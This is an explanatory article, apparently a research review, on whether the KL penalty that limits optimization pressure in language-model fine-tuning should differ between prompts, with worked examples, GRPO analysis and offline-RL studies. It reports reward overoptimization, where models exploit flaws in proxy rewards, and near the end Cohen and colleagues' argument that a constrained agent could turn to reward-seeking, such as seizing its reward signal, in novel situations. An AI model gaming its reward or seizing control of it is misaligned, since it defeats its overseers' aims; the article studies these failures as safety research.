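# Should the permitted amount of optimization pressure vary from one input to another?

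## What optimization pressure is and how training limits it

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on prompts where each response receives a score. Optimization pressure is how strongly this later training, or a selection step after it, favors high-scoring responses over the ones the model would otherwise give. The score is an imperfect measure of quality, and with enough pressure a model produces responses that score well for reasons other than quality. Developers therefore limit the pressure, usually with the same setting for every prompt in a training run. Whether the limit should depend on the prompt is an open question.

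A training run might include two kinds of prompt. One is a competition mathematics problem with a known integer answer, which a short program compares with the model's final answer. The other is a request for medical advice. No program can check the advice, so a reward model scores it. This is a second neural network, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. The program is rarely wrong about the final answer, but the reward model may overrate long or confident answers. If the same limit on optimization pressure applies to both prompts, a limit loose enough to get the full benefit of the program may let the medical answers drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, while one tight enough for the medical answers holds back improvement in mathematics.

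The Chinese company DeepSeek used a similar mixture to train its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the last stage of reinforcement learning combined rule-based checks for mathematics, code and logic with learned reward models for general requests. This stage kept most settings from an earlier one, which used a single coefficient, 0.001, for the penalty on departing from a reference model. But DeepSeek included the general prompts and their preference-based reward only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on that reward could lead the model to exploit the reward's flaws. One plot shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. The two kinds of prompt therefore probably shared a penalty but received different amounts of optimization pressure. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that, for a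 later model, different domains benefited from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

### The penalty and its solution

The score that training optimizes, whether it comes from a reward model or a checker, is the proxy reward: it stands in for the true quality that developers care about and cannot measure directly. The reference model is the model before optimization. To say how far training has moved a model from its reference, researchers use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Write x for the input (a prompt, or for a game-playing or robotic agent the state it is in), y for a response, π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference. Then

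KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat. The divergence is zero when each response has the same probability under both models, and large when the new model often gives responses that were rare under the reference. For example, if the reference gave a particular response one time in fifty and the new model always gives it, the divergence is log 50, or about 3.9 nats.

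The usual way to limit pressure is to charge for this movement. Training then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the proxy reward and the penalty coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat. A larger β means a tighter limit. This penalty was still the most popular method of its kind in 2026, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject.

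The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution, π\*, by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by whatever constant Z(x) makes the results add up to one. In terms of π\*, the quantity to minimize is KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*. Hence the best policy under the penalty is

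π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt affect the solution, because a constant added to every response's score cancels in Z(x). The solution multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the gap between their scores, so halving β has the same effect as doubling every gap. The solution treats each prompt separately, but a real network shares its weights across prompts and only approximates it.

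A small example, whose probabilities and scores come from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows the formula at work. One prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true quality with a spurious feature that C has in abundance, and comes out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the reference model's usual output this looks like a decent proxy, since it ranks A well above B and C hardly ever appears. Applying the solution at several values of β gives:

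| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |

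At first, a looser limit moves probability from B to A, and both proxy reward and true quality improve. Once B has almost vanished, the only way left to gain proxy reward is to move probability from A to C, which scores 0.02 higher on the proxy but half a point lower in true quality. Proxy reward therefore rises all the way down the table, while true quality peaks near β = 0.04 and ends below where it began. The best value of β depends on the prompt and the errors in its proxy. If C's proxy score were equal to its true quality, no value of β would lower true quality.

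### Other ways to set the pressure

A developer can cap the divergence instead of penalizing it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) formulate the problem as maximizing expected proxy reward while keeping the KL divergence, averaged over prompts, to at most K nats, where K is a KL budget. A budget can instead apply to each prompt separately. Some training code combines features of a penalty and a cap by using a feedback controller that raises or lowers the penalty weight β to keep the divergence near a target.

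Best-of-N needs no training at all. The model draws N responses, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The divergence this produces is at most

log N − (N−1)/N,

which is about 1.8 nats for N = 16. Much of the literature treats the expression as exact. It is an upper bound, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out, crediting the proof to Beirami and colleagues. With the three responses above, 16 draws include at least one C about 28% of the time, and the actual divergence is only about 1.0 nat. The same N can therefore mean different distances on different prompts.

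The number of training steps is another limit, and an important one in practice. Without a penalty, the divergence keeps growing as training goes on, so stopping early caps it. DeepSeek's 400 steps of preference reward were one such limit. In the stage whose settings it published in detail, the company also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. When the reference moves like this, the penalty limits recent drift but not the total.

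### Overoptimization

The rise and fall in the table's last column is overoptimization, in which proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first careful measurement of it in language models. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model.

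Gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fit were

best-of-N: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. (The original writes them as α and β, and that β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient.) For best-of-N the gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone at d = a/b, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly: its gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N form on data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at N = 60,000, where it held up.

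Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimized further before the gold reward declined. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The size of the optimized model hardly mattered, since the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter model as for the smaller one. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Adding a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

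They also offered an explanation for the two terms. If the proxy were true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise. The true gain would then be a fixed fraction of the apparent gain, Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)), and would never become a loss. The decline must therefore come mostly from something else, and they suggested that optimization produces responses outside the range the proxy was trained on.

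Aouad and colleagues have since derived the square-root relationship. In a simplified setting where the true rewards of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no method that stays within K nats can gain more than σ√(2K). If the method learns only from M comparisons, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant, it also cannot gain more than σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), however large K is, so the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

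All these curves are averages over prompts. When the average peaks at some number of nats, some prompts may have peaked long before and others may still be improving, and the experiment was not designed to tell them apart. The decline after the peak is also not inevitable. Wahi gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that differs from true quality by a constant. More selection cannot hurt in that case because the proxy ranks every response correctly.

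Overoptimization still occurs with newer models and reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a story-writing model against a judge that reasons before its verdict. The model's rating by a separate, larger judge fell from a peak of 803 to 501 by step 460. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) saw a decline begin within a few hundred steps on models including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. How soon the decline begins depends on the proxy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that, on medical prompts, a model trained with a weak judge peaked at step 200 on an outside benchmark and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while one trained with a strong judge was still improving at the end.

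### Three training algorithms

Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model samples responses, the proxy scores them, and a second learned network, the value function, predicts what score to expect. Training then makes responses that score higher than predicted more likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move too far from the most recent version of the model in one update, while the KL penalty penalizes the total distance from the reference model.

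GRPO (group relative policy optimization), DeepSeek's method, drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt (16 for R1) and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. Most versions also divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, the reward gives no signal for that prompt.

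DPO (direct preference optimization) uses no separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above so that β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] serves as the reward, and trains the model to give the preferred response in each pair a higher value than the rejected one. The same β therefore limits the optimization pressure. Overoptimization still occurs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

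### Grounds for varying the limit

None of these methods requires the limit to be the same for every prompt. β could be a function of x in the objective without changing the form of the solution. It is less clear what that function should depend on, but there are three candidates. The first is difficulty, which researchers usually measure by the pass rate, the share of the model's attempts at a prompt that the checker accepts. The second is confidence in the proxy on that prompt, measured for instance by how closely several separately trained reward models agree about it. The third is how much harm a bad response could do. The mathematics problem and the medical request differ in all three, and rules based on different candidates could set different limits.

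## Same penalty or same distance: two meanings of treating inputs alike

A developer can treat all prompts alike in two ways. One is to use the same β everywhere, so that a nat of divergence from the reference model carries the same reward penalty on every prompt. The other is to give each prompt the same KL budget, so that the model may move equally far from the reference on all of them. The two rules generally coincide only if the rewards are spread out in the same way on every prompt. Otherwise, a shared β moves the model further on some prompts than on others, and keeping the distance equal requires a different β for different prompts.

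### How far one price lets a model move

Take a single prompt and write t for 1/β and Λ(t) for log Z, where Z, the normalizing constant in the solution under the penalty, is the average of exp(t·r) over the reference model's responses. The log of the ratio between new and old probability is then t·r − Λ(t), and its average over the optimized model's responses is the divergence:

KL = t·Λ′(t) − Λ(t).

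Here Λ′(t), the derivative, is the optimized model's mean reward. When t is small, Λ(t) is approximately μt + σ²t²/2, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the reward under the reference model. Substituting this gives

gain in mean reward ≈ σ²/β

KL ≈ σ²/(2β²).

Both formulas are exact if the reward is normally distributed. At a fixed penalty β, doubling the reward's standard deviation σ therefore quadruples the distance. Eliminating β gives a gain of σ√(2·KL), which is the upper bound Aouad and colleagues derived for normal rewards.

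Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, obtained the same expression for the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the optimized model. For a checker that returns 1 or 0, the variance is p(1−p), where p is the pass rate, so the formula becomes p(1−p)/(2β²). They present this as a lower bound, but it is only an approximation, because at p = 0.5 their divergence is exactly log cosh(1/(2β)), which is smaller than the formula's value of 1/(8β²) for every β.

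The approximation fails badly when β is small. With a pass/fail reward, the distance stops growing once the model passes every time, at log(1/p) nats, where p is the initial pass rate. Suppose two prompts have pass rates of 50% and 2%. At β = 1, the first moves 0.11 nats and the second 0.02. At β = 0.1, the first moves 0.69 nats, almost its maximum, and the second moves 3.9. The second prompt now moves further, so the claim that prompts of middling difficulty move furthest under the same β holds only for weak optimization.

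### Why one price is best when the reward is reliable

Suppose the proxy reward can be trusted completely, and the developer wants the highest average reward for a given average KL divergence. How should the developer divide it among prompts?

By the formulas above, raising t slightly, by dt, raises a prompt's mean reward by Λ″(t)·dt and its KL by t·Λ″(t)·dt. The ratio is 1/t, which is β, so the last increment of divergence adds reward at a rate of β per nat, whatever the distribution of rewards. If two prompts have different values of β, shifting a little divergence from the one with the smaller β to the one with the larger raises the average reward and leaves the average KL unchanged. Returns diminish as a prompt's divergence grows, so such shifts raise the average reward only until both prompts have the same β. How often each prompt occurs makes no difference, since frequency multiplies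 its reward and its divergence equally.

The Lagrangian gives the same result. Maximizing average reward under a cap on average KL means maximizing E[r − λ·KL] for some multiplier λ, which separates into one problem per prompt, each with the same penalty coefficient λ.

For example, two equally common prompts, A and B, might have normally distributed rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 2.

| Rule | Prompt | β | KL (nats) | Gain in reward |
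|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same price | A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Same price | B | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Same distance | A | 0.63 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Same distance | B | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.16 |

The average KL is 1.25 nats under both rules. The mean gain is 2.5 with the same penalty and about 2.37 with the same distance, because at 1.25 nats each, a little more KL raises the reward twice as much on B as on A. When rewards are normal, using the same distance gives a fraction of the best possible gain equal to the mean of the standard deviations divided by their root mean square, which is about 95% here. The fraction would be under a third if one prompt in ten had a standard deviation of 1 and the rest had 0, because most of the KL would go to prompts where it could not raise the reward.

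Large differences in reward between prompts are not a reason to vary β, because a single β already lets the policy move further on prompts where there is more reward to gain.

The result requires rewards to be comparable between prompts. If a developer multiplies the rewards for one kind of prompt by ten, a fixed β has the same effect there as dividing β by ten would have had with the original rewards. A checker's 1 for a correct integer and a reward model's score for medical advice have no natural common unit, so somebody has to choose how to convert between them. An equal KL budget avoids this choice, because rescaling a prompt's rewards doesn't change its best policy under the budget. But it also discards the information in the spread of rewards, even when that information is good.

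### Limits set state by state in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers who train simulated robots have claimed a larger benefit from varying limits than this argument allows. In *Train Once, Get a Family*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn first from recorded behavior and then by acting in the environment. The policy that produced the recordings corresponds to the reference model. Training keeps the agent close to that policy because the agent can't reliably estimate the value of actions missing from the recordings. Existing methods set the strength of this constraint with one coefficient for all states. Wang and colleagues proposed FamO2O, which chooses a coefficient for each state, and offered a proof that this raises the upper bound on performance.

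The proof has two parts. Proposition 3.4 compares a cap of ε on the average KL with a separate cap ε_s at each state s. For any ε, it states, some set of state caps has a best achievable value at least as high as that of the average cap. Proposition 3.5 gives the best policy under state caps. It has the usual exponential form, with a coefficient that depends on the state. (Their coefficient multiplies the reward term, so it corresponds to 1/β here and a larger value means a looser limit.)

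The proof of "at least as high" considers state caps whose average, weighted by how often the reference policy visits each state, is exactly ε. Any policy within the average cap satisfies some such set of state caps, and any policy that satisfies one of these sets also satisfies the average cap, so the best value under well-chosen state caps equals the best value under the average cap. State caps can do strictly better only if their weighted average exceeds ε, and an average cap raised to that same level would then do at least as well.

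Proposition 3.5 does not support the claim. In its proof, the coefficient at a state is d(s)/μ_s, where d(s) is how often the reference policy visits the state and μ_s is the value of relaxing that state's cap slightly. If the caps divide a given average divergence optimally, μ_s is proportional to d(s), so the coefficient is the same at every state. In the example above, caps of 0.5 and 2 nats lead to a single β of 1, while caps of 1.25 nats each lead to two different values of β and less reward. If the values are trustworthy, a coefficient that has to vary is a sign that the caps divide the divergence badly.

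FamO2O nevertheless performed well in experiments. It has one network that can act at any coefficient and a second that is trained to pick the coefficient for the current state that maximizes estimated value. Wang and colleagues added it to two existing algorithms, AWAC and IQL, and tested them on 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots. Each dataset's score is normalized so that 100 is roughly expert level. AWAC's total score rose from 773.0 to 958.6, and IQL's rose from 1,146.9 to 1,250.3. On the nine locomotion datasets, adaptive coefficients also beat every fixed coefficient the researchers tried, with non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

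If the theorem cannot explain the gains, what does? One ablation is helpful. Wang and colleagues replaced the network that picks coefficients with a random selector and left the rest of the method alone. These are the results for IQL on the three datasets for a hopping robot, and in total:

| Dataset | IQL | Random coefficients | FamO2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 65.4 | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 91.0 | 80.9 | 97.6 |
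| Hopper, medium-expert | 76.5 | 77.1 | 87.3 |
| All nine locomotion datasets | 718.3 | 730.7 | 772.0 |

The medium dataset contains recordings of fairly uniform quality, and random coefficients gave most of the improvement there, so matching them to states added little. The other two mix good behavior with bad, and on those random selection scored 10 to 17 points below FamO2O. Over all nine datasets, random selection achieved less than a quarter of the gain. This suggests that choosing coefficients by state helps, at least where the quality of the data varies.

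The cause of FamO2O's gain is less clear. FamO2O does not keep total divergence at the original algorithm's level, so some of the gain may come from moving a different distance overall, although the sweep of fixed coefficients makes that unlikely to be the full explanation. The training rule also departs from the exact solution by dropping the normalizing constant for each state, as AWAC's does, and a coefficient that varies by state might partly compensate for this. Finally, the theory treats the states that the agent will visit as fixed, whereas an early action changes which states come later.

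Errors in the value estimates are another candidate, and the most relevant to language models. In Wang and colleagues' small maze, the recordings showed the shortest path near one crossing and random wandering near another. FamO2O learned to stay close to the recordings near the first crossing and to depart from them near the second. But the network that picks coefficients maximizes the same estimates that may be wrong, so it can't independently detect an error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that it mattered less in practice when they excluded extreme coefficients.

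In *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025) vary the limit explicitly because value estimates are more reliable in some states than in others. A Bellman update revises the estimated value of a state using the reward received and the estimated value of the next state, so errors can spread between states. They argue that an agent should trust these estimates where it has plenty of data and stay closer to the recorded actions where it has little. A network sets the coefficient for each state. The coefficient rises when the recorded action is too improbable under the learned policy and falls when it is probable enough. The threshold is a number of standard deviations from the policy's mean action, and it loosens during training.

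This is closer to a rule about distance than a rule about penalty. At a given time, all states share the same threshold, measured in standard deviations, and the coefficient adjusts to enforce it. The coefficient therefore responds to data density only indirectly.

Across 12 locomotion datasets, the method raised the total scores of two standard algorithms, TD3+BC from 1,000.8 to 1,116.7 and CQL from 1,030.4 to 1,139.1. The gains on six maze tasks were larger, from 131.8 to 276.0 for TD3+BC and from 294.1 to 406.8 for CQL. These totals reflect two changes, because the method combines adaptive coefficients with a selection step that applies the constraint only to recorded actions that seem good. Luo and colleagues report that adaptive coefficients alone did not work well on poor data, since they pulled the agent towards bad actions. Their ablation does favor adaptive over fixed coefficients,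 so the coefficients account for some of the improvement.

Both methods provide some evidence for varying a limit when the estimates being optimized are more accurate at some states than at others, but neither shows that varying the limit helps when the estimates are right.

### From a limit at every state to a limit on average

An equal distance for every input was once the theoretical starting point. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, wanted updates that could never make a policy worse. They proved that the new policy's performance is at least a certain estimate, computed on states from the old policy, minus C·max KL. The maximum is over all states, and

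C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²,

where γ is the discount on future rewards and ε here is the largest advantage in absolute value, meaning how much better or worse an action can be than the policy's average. An update that increases this lower bound is guaranteed to be an improvement.

The guarantee depends on the largest KL at any state because a policy that changes a lot at even one state can reach states where the old estimates no longer apply. But setting the penalty coefficient C to its theoretical value would make the steps tiny, so Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a cap on the KL. Capping it at every state was also impractical "due to the large number of constraints", so their algorithm, TRPO, caps the average KL over the states the old policy visits.

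*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO) tested the substitution only on the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, where a cap on the maximum was still feasible. Learning was somewhat slower under the maximum cap than under the average cap, and the reported conclusion was that the two have similar effects. This is thin evidence for larger problems. An average cap also allows large changes in rarely visited states. With TRPO's usual cap of 0.01 nats, the policy could diverge by a full nat in a state that makes up 1% of visits if it stayed the same in all the others. Zhang, Li and Li (2019), in *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control*, proposed algorithms that aim for a new action distribution within the cap at each sampled state, and reported that these constrained the divergence more effectively than TRPO did.

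Achiam, Held and colleagues later gave a theoretical justification in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), where they proved a bound in terms of average divergence. They noted that the choice of constraint had until then been "heuristically motivated". With an average cap of δ, one update can reduce performance by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)², where ε is now the largest average advantage of the new policy at any state. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is about 1,400 times ε, so the bound supports using an average cap but is too loose to predict much about how well it will work. The bound also still depends on a maximum over states, through ε.

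TRPO's experiments compare a fixed penalty with a fixed distance, but over time rather than between inputs. An otherwise similar algorithm with a fixed penalty coefficient managed the two easier tasks but failed to make the hopping and walking robots move forward, while TRPO, with the same KL cap for each update, succeeded at all of them. Schulman and colleagues inferred that a fixed distance is a more robust way to choose step sizes. This fits the point about units, since the scale of the advantages changes as a policy improves, and a fixed penalty then produces a different step each time. The result does not directly show how to divide a given amount of divergence between inputs within one update. TRPO also measures divergence from the previous policy, not from a permanent reference model, so its cap limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves in total.

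### The hidden change of price in GRPO

Language-model developers who set one β may not be charging one price if they train with GRPO, because it usually divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, σ. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) writes out the standard objective: the divided rewards are in one term, and the KL penalty is in another that has no such division. Apart from clipping, training on a prompt therefore pursues

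E[r]/σ − β·KL,

which is the same as (E[r] − βσ·KL)/σ. Measured in the original reward, the penalty coefficient is βσ. It is lower on prompts where the rewards are less spread out.

For a pass/fail reward with pass rate p, σ is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.14 at 2%. The penalty is therefore about 3.6 times weaker at 2% than at 50%, and it is equally weak at 98%. The adjustment weakens the penalty most on prompts where the model nearly always gets the same result, whether they are hard or easy.

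Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* how this affects distance. After the division, every prompt has a reward variance of 1, so the KL at the optimum is 1/(2β²) plus smaller terms, whatever the value of p. GRPO with the division is therefore roughly a rule of equal distance, and GRPO without it (a variant called Dr. GRPO, which also changes how the loss treats length) is a rule of equal penalty. By the argument for reliable rewards, GRPO without the division should be better, because a checker is about as reliable as a proxy can be.

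In practice the contrast is less sharp. The formula assumes weak optimization, and the terms it leaves out are not small when a prompt's pass rate is far from 50%. At β = 2 the formula gives 0.125 nats for any prompt, but the exact figures are 0.11 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.98 at 2%. With the coefficient of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1, the formula gives 500,000 nats, though a model needs only 3.9 to turn a 2% pass rate into 100%. A penalty that weak hardly constrains either prompt, and the number of training steps has more effect on how far the model moves.

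GRPO also has to estimate σ from a small group of responses. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 16 contains no correct response 72% of the time. All the rewards are then equal, so only the penalty, if there is one, updates the model on that prompt, pulling it back towards its reference. When exactly one response is correct, the measured σ is 0.24, while the true value is 0.14. Averaged over all possible groups, the penalty is about 1.9 times weaker on the 2% prompt than on the 50% prompt, instead of 3.6 times.

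A prompt with a weaker penalty can still change more slowly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with pass/fail rewards, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the group's σ even after dividing by σ, and would be proportional to σ² without the division. So the 2% prompt still receives smaller updates than the 50% prompt and may move less in a run of fixed length, even though it could move further before the penalty stopped it.

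The effect on results may be modest. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on grade-school mathematics. Dropping both the division by σ and the normalization by response length gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method. That difference is about the size of the variation between runs, and the experiment was too short to show where each prompt would settle.

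The division matters more when interpreting an experiment on varying β. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, for instance, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to nine kinds of reasoning task with a single penalty coefficient in the objective. Because the division comes before the penalty, the effective coefficient still differed between prompts whose rewards had different spreads. A developer who wants the same effective coefficient for every prompt can divide by a single standard deviation for the whole batch. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares this option with the usual division by each prompt's own standard deviation, and notes that only the usual method adapts the factor to each prompt.

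### What would justify different prices

The case for one β depended on trusting the reward. Return to prompts A and B, and suppose that three quarters of the variance in B's proxy reward is noise while A's proxy is perfect. By the formula for normal noise that Gao and colleagues used, only a quarter of the apparent gain on B is then real. The average KL is 1.25 nats in each case:

| Rule | β on A | β on B | True gain on A | True gain on B | Mean true gain |
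|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same price | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same distance | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| Best division | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Equal distances now work better than an equal penalty, because B's large spread is mostly noise and a single β lets the policy move further on B in response to it. The best rule goes beyond equalizing distances and sets β four times higher on B, where a unit of proxy reward brings a quarter as much real benefit. Similarly, if a nat of divergence on medical prompts does four times the expected damage of a nat on mathematics prompts, and the developer caps total damage instead of average KL, the same Lagrangian argument gives a β four times higher on the medical prompts.

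Any argument for varying β has to include a difference between inputs, either in the reward's errors or in the harm from a bad response. Greater variation in rewards on some prompts is not enough. The same requirement applies to methods that choose β for each training example in DPO.

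## Why one KL limit permits more on some inputs than on others

Unfamiliar inputs may justify a different limit even if the reward model makes the same mistakes on every input. The more often the reference model already gives a bad response, the more common that response can become under a given limit. So if the reference model gives bad responses more often on unfamiliar inputs, the same limit permits more of them there.

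### The cost of an unlikely response

Suppose the reference model gives some kind of response with probability p, adding up all its possible wordings. As in the earlier examples, making such a response certain costs −ln p nats. Raising the probability only part of the way, from p to q, costs

q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln[(1−q)/(1−p)].

| Reference probability of the bad response | Nats needed to make it certain | Highest probability within 2 nats |
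|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 18% |

Using the same KL penalty coefficient β for every input has a similar effect. Suppose a bad response has probability p under the reference model and all other responses have the same proxy reward. By the exponential solution, the bad response becomes as likely as all the others together once its proxy reward exceeds theirs by β·ln[(1−p)/p]. This threshold is 4.6β if p is 1% and 13.8β if p is one in a million. A reward error that put the bad response 8β above the others would raise its probability to about 97% in the first case, but only to about 0.3% in the second.

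The last column of the table is a reason not to overstate the contrast. From top to bottom, the reference probability falls by a factor of 10,000, but the permitted probability falls by a factor of only about three. Even a tight KL limit can let a very rare response become fairly common.

The argument also requires that the reference model spread its probability more widely in unfamiliar situations and put some of it on bad responses that the proxy overrates. There is a theoretical case that an ideal imitator of human behavior would do this.

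### A theorem about novel situations

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the reference model from the policy that developers actually trust, such as the behavior of careful people, which the reference model only imitates. A model can stay close to a good imitation without staying close to the trusted policy. Suppose people never take a certain action, the reference model takes it 1% of the time, and the optimized model is identical to the reference model. The divergence from the people to the reference model is then only 0.01 nats, and the divergence from the optimized model to the reference model is zero, but the divergence from the optimized model to the people is infinite.

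The theorem, "Little constraint in novel situations", concerns an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The imitator considers every computable rule that might describe how people act and gives each a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of the rule's program in bits. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes people.

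Now let an agent maximize a reward function U while staying close to this imitator, and let E be an event that has never happened before. For any level of expected reward v below the maximum, there is a policy that does better than v from the moment E happens and whose KL divergence from the imitator is less than

[K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d] · ln 2 nats.

K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers general-purpose code, such as a search through possible actions. (The published statement divides by log 2, but the last step of the proof multiplies by it.)

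The proof pairs every rule the imitator considers with a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts reward-seeking. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, where Δ is the number of bits in the brackets, so the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Data seen before E can't change this ratio, because the two rules agree until then. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's weight is therefore on rules that predict reward-seeking, and making reward-seeking certain requires a KL divergence of at most −ln(2^−Δ) = Δ·ln 2 nats. If Δ were 20 bits, that would be 13.9 nats, about the same as for the one-in-a-million response.

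The construction relies on E being new. If E had already happened many times and people had not responded by pursuing reward, the twins would have predicted wrongly and lost most of their weight. The imitator can learn that people don't respond to familiar events this way.

More training data does not help much. The bound does not depend on how well people behaved, and it depends on the amount of data only because the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex as experience accumulates. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent with a fixed lifetime KL budget could imitate people without using any of it until something simple and new happened, and then use all of it.

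Whether that would be dangerous depends on further assumptions. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward requires unacceptable behavior, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and that the agent is capable enough to discover this. The size of the bound also matters. They describe d as small, but even 100 bytes of code is 800 bits, or about 550 nats. A single answer would normally be allowed far less than that. The figure is less reassuring for an agent with one budget for a long period of activity, because 550 nats over a million tokens is less than 0.001 nats per token.

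A language model is not a Solomonoff inductor, and the theorem doesn't show that language models spread their probability the same way. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem with it is a reason to worry about systems that come closer to it.

### The silent teacher

Their experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral's base model played the student and was also the reference model for the teacher. A smaller model, DistilBERT, rated how positive each student reply was from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward.

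Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token, but could not find a value that worked. Either the agent found a high-scoring strategy and the penalty became negligible beside the reward, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never improved. They then built a hard KL limit for each conversation into the network, which chose how much of the remaining budget to use at each token. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, and four had 10 nats. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

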